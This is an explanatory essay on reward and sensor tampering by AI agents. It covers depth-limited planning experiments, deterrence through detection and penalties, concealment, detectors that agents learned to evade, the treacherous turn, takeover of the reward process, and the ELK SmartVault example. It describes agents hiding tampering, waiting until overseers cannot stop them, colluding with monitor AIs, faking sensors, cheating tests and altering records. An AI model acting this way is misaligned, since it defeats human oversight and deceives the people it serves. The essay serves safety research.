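With accurate guidance, the agent did what its designers intended at a depth of 1. As the depth increased, it began to block the camera from some starting positions, and eventually from all of them. Lindner, a co-author of the experiment, explained this gradual change in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). From some starting positions, fewer steps separate the preparation for tampering from the reward, so the agent starts tampering at a lower depth. The overall rate of tampering can therefore rise smoothly even if each position has a sharp threshold.

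### Noisy guidance

The researchers then made the guidance less reliable by adding normally distributed random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation ranging from 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, a typical error was nearly as large as the reward for a whole box. With noisier guidance, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. At shallow search depths, it relied mostly on the noisy guidance and often failed.

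Lindner told Filan that noise in the guidance hardly changes how many steps the agent needs to discover the tampering, but raises how many it needs to do better than its guidance. The range of safe depths therefore shrinks from the lower end. Lindner recalled that roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behavior with noisy guidance, though he had expected the noise to do more damage.

Lindner also thought that random noise was a fairly mild test. Tampering usually takes several particular steps in the right order, and random errors are unlikely to favor all of them. Guidance with a systematic bias could be worse, especially if the bias favored the steps that prepare for tampering.

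In another version, the agent had no guidance. It needed to search deeper to do the task at all, but it avoided tampering better than an agent with very noisy guidance. This version is the closest to Armstrong's and the most useful for judging the effect of depth, because guidance can't explain the agent's behavior. As search depth increases, the agent goes through the same three stages as Armstrong's robot: it fails, then it delivers one box, then it blocks the camera.

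An agent that looks three steps ahead may leave the camera alone, but it may also leave the boxes alone, so the early part of that sequence doesn't show that short-sighted agents are safer. To learn whether a shorter search depth prevents tampering without ruining the agent, we have to look at the depths where it succeeds at the task. Camera Dropbox has a range of depths where the agent does the task without tampering, and so does Armstrong's world, between depths 6 and 16.

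### Making the camera harder to block

If the agent starts tampering once it can see a complete tampering plan, a plan with more steps should delay tampering. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the two solid boxes with four semi-transparent ones. Depending on the version, the agent had to put one, two or three boxes in front of the camera to block its view.

When the agent needed more boxes, it still behaved as intended at greater search depths. This is the experiment's best evidence about what causes the tampering. Greater depth alone might make an agent more likely to tamper for many reasons, but here the researchers changed the length of the preparation, and the depth at which tampering began changed with it. With four boxes available, some agents also pushed in more than two, which the researchers counted as a more severe form of the same behavior.

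Making the grid larger didn't help in the same way. The agent needed more steps to block the camera, but it also needed more steps to deliver a single box. Competent behavior and tampering therefore both began at greater search depths, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A designer's room to choose a safe depth comes from the difference in length between the honest plan and the tampering plan.

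In practice the designer won't know that difference. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of a reward hack is usually unknown, so the designer has to estimate it cautiously. A designer can list every plan in a 4 by 4 grid, but in an office might count the three steps it takes to cover a camera with a box and overlook the light switch. Because the shortest tampering plan sets the limit, missing a single shortcut makes the estimate wrong.

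Nobody seems to have independently repeated the experiment across the full range of depths. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a replication that focuses on the guidance, tested only horizons of 1 and 4 and left longer ones to future work.

### Why more depth can reverse a choice

In Armstrong's world, the robot never goes back to honest behavior once it discovers how to block the camera. But greater depth does not always push an agent in one direction. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which the agent's choice changes twice as depth increases.

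The agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, and after that it has no more choices to make. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100. The lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. The agent adds up only the rewards within its planning depth:

| Planning depth | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

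The one-step planner gets the best possible result only because the path that looks better at first happens to be better in the end. The two-step planner looks further ahead but does far worse. A planner that looks all the way to the end can't do worse than either, because it adds up exactly the rewards it will receive. Short of that, looking further ahead isn't guaranteed to improve the result.

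The lower path can stand for preparation, false reward and a penalty, like the path of 0, 50 and −50 in the earlier example about discounting. An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't tamper, one that looks two steps ahead does, and one that looks three steps ahead leaves the sensor alone. Someone who tested only the first two agents would conclude that planning further ahead causes tampering, while someone who tested only the last two would conclude that it prevents it. Each conclusion would fit the agents tested but not all three.

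How often such reversals occur depends on the world. Filan suggested to Lindner that they should be rare if each reward tends to resemble the one before it, because the next two steps are then usually a better guide to the distant future than the next step alone. Lindner liked the idea but said his team hadn't found assumptions that they were really happy with and that led to a strong guarantee.

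A related problem in games research is *lookahead pathology*, in which a program that searches deeper makes worse decisions. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), researchers in the 1980s found it in artificial games, and later work found it in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. It is strongest when players have many possible moves, when neighboring positions have unrelated values, and when the program's estimate of a position can take only a few values. The second condition is close to the opposite of Filan's. Most real games don't have the problem, and deeper search was a large part of why the chess computer Deep Blue succeeded.

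The causes differ, however. A game program usually stops its search at positions whose value it can only estimate, and when those estimates are poor, searching deeper can lead to worse moves. In the decision problem above, every reward the agent counts is accurate, and it chooses badly only because it leaves out later rewards.

An agent can also tamper when it looks fewer steps ahead than the full tampering plan takes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may carry out the preparation by accident, because the same steps look good for another reason. Suppose a tampering plan takes 17 steps, and its first 8 are also the start of the best plan an agent can find when it looks 10 steps ahead. Once the agent has taken those 8 steps, the remaining 9 are within the range it can see.

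Because of this, the researchers can't prove that limiting planning to M steps rules out every hack longer than M steps. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, since schemes that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable for a scheme with many unusual steps, but it is less reassuring when the preparation resembles ordinary work, as it might for a robot that moves boxes in front of a camera all day.

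### A blocked camera that nobody checks

Both worlds make concealment unusually easy. The camera reacts when a box goes into the hole, but nothing reacts when a box blocks its view. No one checks why the picture has changed or counts the boxes afterwards. The planner also has a perfect model of the camera and its rule, which is the most demanding item on Armstrong's list of what the robot must know.

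The deterrence argument therefore doesn't apply here, because there is no penalty to foresee. The overseer can only end the episode, and a box in the right place prevents that until the last delivery. The results support the concealment argument for cases where concealment always works, but they can't show how common those cases are.

Small changes to the rules would change the result. If the episode also ended whenever a box blocked the camera's view, the agent would lose its chance to deliver anything, so it would have no reason to block the camera at any search depth. If an overseer instead checked the camera ten steps after the second delivery and took away 2 units of reward, the plan's total reward would be negative. An agent that planned far enough ahead to foresee the check would deliver one box and stop, but one that foresaw the second delivery and not the check would still block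 the camera.

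## When expecting to be caught deters tampering

The deterrence argument is about overseers who, unlike those in the camera worlds, check for tampering and can act on what they find. Its logic comes from the economics of crime. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace it to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Applied to sensors, the argument needs four premises:

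1. The agent's plan reaches as far ahead as the detection.
2. The agent's model predicts the detection.
3. Detection costs the agent something by its own measure.
4. No plan that the agent can afford avoids detection.

If all four are true, an agent that plans well won't tamper with its sensor. Planning further ahead can help the agent foresee being caught in the distant future. But it can't make the agent care about being caught, and it gives the agent more time to prepare a way to avoid detection.

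### Three plans at different depths

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. An agent chooses one of three plans at the start and sticks to it. Honest work earns 0.5 at every step. Crude tampering earns 1 at each of the first four steps, then the overseer discovers it and the agent earns 0 at every later step. Concealed tampering earns 0 during ten steps of preparation and 1 at every step after that, assuming for now that the overseer never discovers it.

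An agent that counts the rewards of the next n steps values the plans like this:

| Steps counted | Honest work | Crude tampering | Concealed tampering | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Crude tampering |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Honest work or crude tampering |
| 14 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Honest work |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Honest work or concealed tampering |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 30 | Concealed tampering |

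An agent does best by tampering crudely when it plans fewer than 8 steps ahead, by working honestly when it plans 8 to 20 steps ahead, and by concealing its tampering when it plans further than that. The deterrence argument therefore holds when the agent's foresight grows from 5 steps to 15, and the concealment argument holds when it grows from 15 to 30.

An agent that discounts future rewards goes through the same sequence. Over an unlimited future, the plans are worth

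honest work: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

crude tampering: (1 − γ⁴) / (1 − γ)

concealed tampering: γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

Crude tampering beats honest work when the discount factor γ is below about 0.841 (γ⁴ < 0.5), and concealed tampering beats it when γ is above about 0.933 (γ¹⁰ > 0.5).

Honest work is the best plan over a range of planning depths only because the overseer discovers crude tampering in less time than the agent needs to prepare concealed tampering. If discovery took more than ten steps, honest work wouldn't be the best plan at any depth.

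Concealment is rarely perfect. Suppose that concealed tampering, once it starts, has a 0.001 chance of discovery at each step, and that discovery again ends all reward. The plan is then worth γ¹⁰ / (1 − 0.999γ), which is more than honest work is worth only when γ is between about 0.934 and 0.999. Above 0.999, honest work is better again, because the agent gives so much weight to the distant future that even a small chance of discovery at each step takes away more expected reward than tampering adds. An agent that adds up reward over a fixed number of steps without discounting switches back to honest work when that number reaches about 1,590.

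This return to honesty assumes that the agent can't lower the chance of discovery. An agent with γ = 0.9995 values honest work at 1,000 and concealed tampering at about 664, so it works honestly. If it could cut the chance of discovery to 0.0001, concealed tampering would be worth about 1,658, so the agent would give up to 658 units of reward to make the cut. The same cut raises the value of concealed tampering by 0.2 at γ = 0.95, by about 7 at 0.99 and by about 405 at 0.999. Planning further ahead therefore gives an agent more reason to prevent discovery, even though it also makes the threat of discovery a stronger deterrent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that holds off tampering until it can stop people from shutting it down.

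### When detection fails to deter

An agent has to plan well past the point of detection for the lost reward to outweigh the gain from tampering. In the example, the overseer acts after four steps, yet an agent that looks five, six or seven steps ahead still tampers. It predicts that its reward will stop, but the four units it gets first are more than it could earn honestly over the steps it considers. A penalty can reduce how far ahead the agent has to look. If an agent looking five steps ahead would also lose 2 units at the fifth step for being discovered, it would expect 2 units from tampering and 2.5 from honest work, so it would work honestly.

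A known end date weakens deterrence. Suppose the agent's reward stops after 15 steps and it can switch plans along the way. It earns 7.5 by working honestly throughout, but 9.5 by working honestly for 11 steps and tampering crudely for the last four, because the overseer discovers the tampering when the agent has no reward left to lose.

Training can create end dates of this kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that care mainly about doing well in training, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. A system that cares only about the current episode may not mind what happens after it has rewarded itself. If a developer later asks it to look for mistakes in its own work and rewards that review separately, the review is a new episode and its outcome doesn't affect the earlier one. A system that believes its whole deployment is one episode would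 have much more reason to worry about a distant audit.

The prospect of detection can't deter even a far-sighted agent if the agent fails to predict it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a thought experiment in which an AI runs a car factory. The factory's controlling computer stands in a separate building, surrounded by alarm sensors, and the agent loses reward if anything comes too close to the computer. The agent paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and sends it in to inject false production figures. Because the agent has never seen a polka-dotted robot near the alarm, it wrongly predicts a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the penalty. The alarm does go off, but the agent doesn't revise its estimate fast enough, and the tampering ends in an explosion. The paper calls such a chain of errors unlikely in a commercially viable system.

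A correct prediction of the chance of being caught also depends on how many inspections the plan covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three. If a robot leaves tape on its sensor permanently, planning three audits ahead instead of one more than doubles the risk of detection it takes into account. A robot that can remove the tape before each audit doesn't face this growing risk.

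Whether the prospect of being caught deters an agent depends on what the agent wants. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which some crimes led to sanctions. One agent, Anchor, was instructed in its profile to create conflict. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on, and in its reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict. Similarly, a robot scored on its sensor readings loses nothing from a reprimand that doesn't change its future readings.

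A weak penalty can deter less than no penalty at all. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation called for certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in every run. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%.

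Weighing costs explains why the model complied more under the large fine than the small one, but not why it complied fully with no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance under the small fine to a study of daycare centers, where more parents came late after the centers introduced a fine, because they saw it as the price of being allowed to come late. Other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed the command in every run with or without the small fine, so they didn't need deterring. The experiment tested purchasing rules, not sensors, but a designer who tells an agent that inspections are rare and penalties are light may similarly lead it to treat tampering as allowed if it accepts the penalty.

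In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether the prospect of an audit would deter five coding models from cheating. In each task, one of the tests contradicted the written specification, so a correct solution had to fail it. In half of the 600 runs, the models also read that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. This notice had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple testing. In a later set of 280 runs, telling the models in one sentence that the specification took priority eliminated cheating. Perhaps the models had assumed that their users mainly wanted the tests to pass, in which case the prospect of a review would not have deterred them.

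Finally, an agent may get around the detector. The clearest case is in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which returns to the apple-collecting world with its movable reward blocks. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize tampering. They reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that estimate passed 0.5. The network detected all the tampering by an agent that had trained without the detector.

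An agent trained with the detector learned to evade it by turning back and forth between two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and avoided triggering the cutoff in 46%. Agents without the detector tampered in 78%, but their results varied by 20 percentage points between runs, so the difference means little. The evading agent learned by trial and error and didn't need to plan its method in advance. It took longer to start tampering than an agent without the detector, so the detector delayed tampering but didn't prevent it.

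### Capping what tampering can earn

Deterrence is easier when tampering has little to offer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, considers an agent that earns reward for every paperclip a sensor counts. If it could make the sensor report 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, tampering would be attractive even with a 1% chance of success. Holtman therefore caps the reward at a constant M, a high estimate of what honest work could produce:

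reward = min(M, sensor reading)

No tampering plan can then earn more than

B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ).

An agent that tampers still gives up the paperclips it could have made in that time, so in some cases the cap is enough to make honest work the better plan.

The three-plan example contains a cap, because tampering earns only twice as much as honest work. The car-factory design from 2020, also by Holtman, uses the same ratio. If tampering earned 1,000 per step instead, crude tampering would be best up to 14 steps of foresight and concealed tampering beyond that, so honest work would never be best. With a cap of 0.6, honest work would be best from 5 to 60 steps of foresight. A cap of 0.5 would remove the incentive to tamper at every planning depth, but the agent would also gain nothing by getting better at its job.

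In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed capping reward and noted that designers might need to cap the total rather than the reward per step. This choice matters most for far-sighted agents, because under a per-step cap they can still gain a lot by tampering for a long time. With a cap of M per step, B is 10M at γ = 0.9 and 100M at γ = 0.99.

### Penalties that match the agent's confidence

Holtman's design also places alarm sensors around the paperclip counter and the agent's computer, and subtracts a penalty when anything sets them off:

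reward = min(M, sensor reading) − β × B × breach

The value of "breach" is 1 while an alarm detects an intrusion and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies during the breach, so the agent doesn't have to plan far past the tampering to count it. If β is above 1, the penalty for a single step of detected tampering is larger than anything the agent could gain by tampering. Even if an agent is 99% sure it can evade the alarm, with β = 200 the plan is worth at most B − 0.01 × 200B = −B.

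Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, gives a more general condition. An agent that expects its deception to succeed with probability P will choose honesty if

P × (value of success) + (1 − P) × (value of failure − penalty) < value of honesty.

A large enough penalty satisfies this condition for any P below 1, and Garcia concludes that honesty is always the better strategy for an agent that isn't certain it can deceive. But the penalty has to grow quickly as the agent's confidence rises. If success is worth 10, failure 0 and honesty 5, the penalty must exceed 40 when P is 0.9, 490 when it is 0.99 and 4,990 when it is 0.999.

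The designer has to set the penalty in advance, without knowing how confident the agent will become. Deterring an agent that plans further ahead can take a larger penalty, because the agent counts more of the reward from successful tampering and has time to prepare until success is more likely. A penalty that deters one agent may therefore be too small for a more far-sighted successor.

Holtman points out that if the penalty were enormous, a capable agent would neglect its work to build defenses around the alarms, because anyone who set them off would trigger the penalty. Those defenses might endanger innocent people. Holtman instead proposes a decoy button inside another alarmed zone. Pressing it gives the agent more reward than tampering could, but also switches the agent off. An agent that learns to fool the alarms should therefore press the button before it tampers with the sensor or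 the computer. In the 2020 paper, Holtman acknowledges that the agent might still stage a fake scene in front of the production sensor.

Larger penalties can also reduce the overseer's reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues model a game between a solver, which may give a misleading answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. Let g be the solver's gain from misleading and D its loss if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns c for catching a misleading answer, pays a for each audit and loses f for a false alarm. The game has an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behavior, when

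chance of an audit = g / D

share of honest answers = (c − a) / (c + f).

The penalty for the solver appears only in the first line. Suppose g = 1, D = 5, c = 1, a = 0.2 and f = 0. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 80% of answers are honest. Doubling D to 10 halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of honest answers at 80%. Halving the cost of an audit instead raises that share to 90%.

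This result assumes that the auditor responds only to its own payoffs. An overseer who commits to a fixed inspection rate can still deter more tampering by raising the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues also find that the equilibrium generally isn't stable, so they adjust both sides' rewards during training. The game does support the usual advice to improve detection before increasing punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends automated checks and inspections aimed at likely faults. Ozer and Nti cite research on human offenders in which the certainty of detection mattered more than the severity of punishment.

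### Correcting rewards after an audit

If an overseer discovers tampering long after the agent has received its reward, the overseer can still correct the recorded rewards and train the agent on them. For example, if a robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent with tape over its sensor, the overseer can change each 1 to 0 or a negative number.

A correction changes the reward for the taping itself, so it can discourage taping even when training optimizes only one step at a time. A fine comes at a later step, so it can discourage taping only if the optimization horizon includes that step.

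The correction also has to be strong enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers and an audit later reveals which ones. The correction suppresses these wrong answers only if it outweighs the ordinary training signal, which still rewards them. The same model parameters produce good and bad answers, so a correction can suppress correct answers too. The paper's remedy is to remove the part of the correction that acts along the direction of ordinary training.

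A later audit deters an agent from tampering only if the agent's objective includes the audit's consequences. An agent that maximizes its final, corrected reward has a reason to avoid a correction next week, but one that maximizes only the reward its sensor reports today does not, even if it predicts the correction perfectly. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, reward-seeking systems are often too short-sighted to be deterred by later discovery, though retroactive training can change that.

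Redwood Research also suggests a way to make a short-sighted system respond to distant results. Developers could base today's reward on a forecast of tomorrow's forecast, and so on up to the final measurement. The system would then have a reason to avoid actions that a later audit would probably expose, even though it optimized only for today's reward. But outsiders might also find it easier to manipulate the system with long-term promises, and a successful attempt to game the final measurement could do more damage. The essay therefore advises against making most of the incentives long-term.

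Frequent corrections alone may make an agent's objective cover a longer period. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argues that if people can revise a reward at any later time, training will select models that act to make the final reward high. Such a model has a reason to avoid tampering that an audit would expose, but also to accept low rewards for a while if doing so lets it take over the computers that store its rewards and edit them. In the three-plan example, the agent becomes honest if corrections extend its view from 5 steps to 15, but it conceals its tampering if they extend its view to 30.

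## When expecting to be caught leads to concealment

An agent that expects to be penalized if it is caught tampering can avoid the penalty by doing its task honestly, by hiding the tampering from its overseer, or by waiting to tamper until the overseer can no longer stop it. The threat of a penalty gives the agent a reason to do any of these, so it doesn't by itself favor honesty.

### Behaving well while weak

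*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues that an AI with goals its developers would object to may cooperate while it is weak and they can still switch it off, then act on those goals once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Smarter versions behave better before the turn, so the developers' tests suggest that intelligence makes AI safer, even though it makes AI more dangerous after the turn.

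Suppose a cleaning robot with a sensor can try to seize control of its reward. Cleaning earns 0.5 per step, a successful attempt earns 1 per step from then on, and a failed attempt ends all reward. An attempt has a 0.6 chance of success now and will have a 0.9 chance in ten steps, during which the robot can clean as usual. With a discount factor of 0.8, an immediate attempt is worth 3 and waiting is worth about 2.7, so the robot tries at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 6 and about 6.4, so it waits. The more patient robot looks honest for longer, and its attempt is much more likely to succeed when it comes.

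But an agent can switch from behaving well to tampering without planning ahead. A robot that counts only the next step cleans while its chance of tampering successfully is below 0.5, and tries to tamper as soon as the chance is higher. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If people could still stop it, the AI might hide this idea until they can't, and only this hiding requires foresight.

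Waiting makes sense only if the agent expects to become stronger and to still be running when it does, though Bostrom argues that some AIs might not need to survive. If an AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they trust the next system more. This plan requires the AI to predict what engineers will conclude from a failure and what they will build afterwards. It could benefit a world-scored agent with the wrong goal, but it would be useless to a sensor-scored agent, which never receives its successor's reward.

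The treacherous turn is hard to test for, because an agent deterred by the overseer behaves the same as one waiting for an opportunity, until that opportunity comes. Developers could stage an opportunity, but this distinguishes the two only if the agent believes the opportunity is real.

### Testing where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced planner would take control of the process that supplies its reward, and then defend it. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent starts without a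 model of the world, so it has to learn what its actions do.

Two models of its reward fit everything the agent has seen. Under the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box, while under the "proximal" model, it is the number in the camera's image. The two models predict the same rewards until something comes between the box and the camera.

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
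2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias toward the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions and no theoretical argument rules out its taking control, then taking control is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

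The first four assumptions lead the agent to run a test, such as holding paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, so it rejects the distal model. Its best plan is now to control what the camera sees. People will want to stop it, and the last two assumptions imply that they will probably lose.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, and the test takes one step and earns 1 if the proximal model is correct and nothing otherwise. If the test confirms that model, the agent can earn 1 on every later step. An agent that considers both models equally likely should run the test if it plans over more than 4 steps. If it gives the proximal model only a 1% probability, it should run the test if it plans over more than 396. A far-sighted agent therefore has reason to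 investigate even an unlikely way of tampering. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for sufficiently short-sighted agents, because the test takes up too much of the time they care about.

An agent could also plan far ahead and still not run the test, like the one Cohen and Hutter designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It judges a plan by the lowest value that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. As long as the distal model is among these, the agent expects to lose a step of useful work by running the test, and a possible gain under the proximal model doesn't make up for that loss. In the example, it declines the test however far ahead it plans. Cohen says he had to design this agent deliberately, and that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce agents that seek the information.

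The third assumption fails for some agents too. A chess program could explain its rewards by supposing that it lives on Earth, where a computer simulates chess games and rewards it for winning. But "winning at chess brings reward" is so much simpler that a rational agent wouldn't test the alternative. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that do economically useful work, because they need a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway.

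One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent through something physical, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Enough complications like this might make the proximal model too implausible to test, and Cohen would like people to study the idea.

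Another objection, from the researcher Alex Turner, is that trained agents needn't want reward at all. Training uses reward to select behavior, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs needn't know or care about the breeder's criteria. Cohen replies that some tasks force an agent to learn its goal as it goes. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to the next has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that evidence. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, but a weaker one for an agent that learned one fixed job in training and no longer needs to look at its reward.

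### Securing the reward

A host asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't simply edit its own memory to show the maximum reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the plan would bring little reward in the long run. The agent can tamper safely only if it first makes sure nobody can intervene. Cohen's agent avoids crude tampering because it expects to be shut down, as in the deterrence argument, but the same expectation leads it to seek power.

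Once it has control, the agent keeps improving its defenses. Cohen says it would take any action that raised its chance of receiving maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. For instance, it might build a system to deflect comets. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

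An agent would guard itself on this scale only if it planned very far ahead. The improvement in Cohen's example removes a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance of losing all future reward. For an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead and expects a reward of 1 at each step, removing that chance is worth at most 0.0009. If building the defense meant giving up 1 unit of reward, the agent would have to look more than about 1.1 million steps ahead before building it. When a host mentioned such tradeoffs, Cohen said that people have a sense that spending energy is bad, but that how to build this into an agent is unclear.

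Defenses take resources and also carry risks. Cohen himself says that an agent almost certain of its reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking its computer apart, because something might go wrong. The same caution should apply to building a new comet defense, especially if anyone who could still interfere might see it. An agent would stop adding defenses once another would add more risk than it removed.

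Capping the reward doesn't defeat the argument, because the agent's reward already has a maximum of 1 and guarding gives it a better chance of receiving that maximum for longer. Developers might instead try to satisfy the agent by giving it 0.99 at every step unless they catch it undermining them. Suppose a successful takeover would bring a reward of 1 per step and a failed one would bring nothing. An agent that fully trusted the developers to keep giving it 0.99 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99%, whatever its discount factor.

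However, the more an agent values the distant future, the less it can rely on someone else's promise to pay. If it thinks there is a 0.001 chance at each step that the payments will stop for good, it needs a 90% chance of success at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 9% at 0.9999.

Developers might also set other AI systems to watch the agent. Cohen doubts that this would work if those systems want reward too, because the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they kept quiet. He also considers two equally capable AIs with directly opposed goals, but thinks the balance between them would be unstable. Either AI would lose most of its influence if its opponent convinced people that it was lying.

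Cohen expects any agent that can't take over the world to be deterred from tampering, because it would be switched off if it did anything that looked bad. That seems too optimistic, because the agent in Camera Dropbox only had to push a box in front of a camera, and a real overseer may leave similar gaps that an agent could exploit without being able to take over the world.

### Adding more sensors

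An overseer can try to close such gaps with more sensors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, estimates how much people would like the picture, and carries out the sequence with the highest estimate. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The one the AI picks might stop a thief, but it might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

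Extra cameras that also watch one another would expose some of these plans. But the AI would then search among the plans that remain. An example with invented numbers shows what happens. The table gives the chance that each plan ends with pictures that people approve of:

| Plan | Steps needed | One camera | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the thief | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
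| Fake one camera's picture | 15 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake two cameras' pictures | 40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Replace the diamond with a copy | 100 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An AI that can search 100 steps ahead tampers in every case, using a more elaborate method with each added camera. An AI that can search 20 steps ahead fakes the picture when there is one camera and stops the thief when there are two. This matches Camera Dropbox, where tampering began at greater search depths when the agent needed more boxes to block the view.

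More cameras would make even the deepest planner honest if they brought every tampering plan below 0.90. Making the honest plan more reliable would also help. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because the approach may fail against sophisticated plans and because they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

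The SmartVault AI needs a good model of what the cameras will show and what people will think of the footage, and it must plan far enough ahead to reach the final image. It doesn't have to wait for years or build up strength.

Designers could leave some sensors out of the AI's score. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that a planner won't fake the readings of these held-out sensors if doing so means giving up anything it cares about, such as effort it could put into the scored sensors. This argument is strong if nothing that happens after the scored readings affects the agent's score. But a far-sighted agent may foresee that a bad reading from a held-out sensor will lead people to switch the agent off, which gives it a reason to fake that reading too.

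Some tampering also fools held-out sensors without extra effort. A convincing copy of the diamond looks right on every camera, including any the AI doesn't know about. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an extreme case in which tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes. If someone broke an egg, the machines could make the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk. The AI might also look for hidden sensors and tamper with any it finds.

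People could instead look for tampering afterwards by asking another AI to design an experiment that would expose it. But an experiment can also fabricate evidence of tampering that never took place, so the overseer might trust only short experiments, which leave less time for fabrication. The Alignment Research Center describes a case in which this rule fails. Suppose an experiment needs N steps to undo and reveal tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. After 200 steps of tampering, an experiment of 10 steps exposes it. After 1,100 steps, the experiment takes 100 steps, which is long enough to fabricate the same evidence from scratch, so the more thorough tampering looks less suspicious. The center says such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

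Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI whether the camera shows what is really in the room. If the AI can predict a faked picture, it must have some internal record of the faking. They consider training a second part of the model to answer questions, using simple cases in which people know the truth. But that part might learn to give the answer a person would conclude from the pictures, which would be correct in all the simple cases. It would then report that a diamond is in the room when the picture is a convincing fake, and the AI would again gain by fooling people.

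### Penalizing the tampering that people catch

When developers catch an AI misbehaving, they can penalize it in training. Cotra argues that this may favor the misbehavior they miss. In one of her examples, a model copies the tests for its code into the code itself, so that the code passes without working. It also alters financial records to show a larger profit. The developers penalize the copied tests, but they don't notice the altered records and keep rewarding them. Training then makes the model less likely to copy tests and more likely to alter records.

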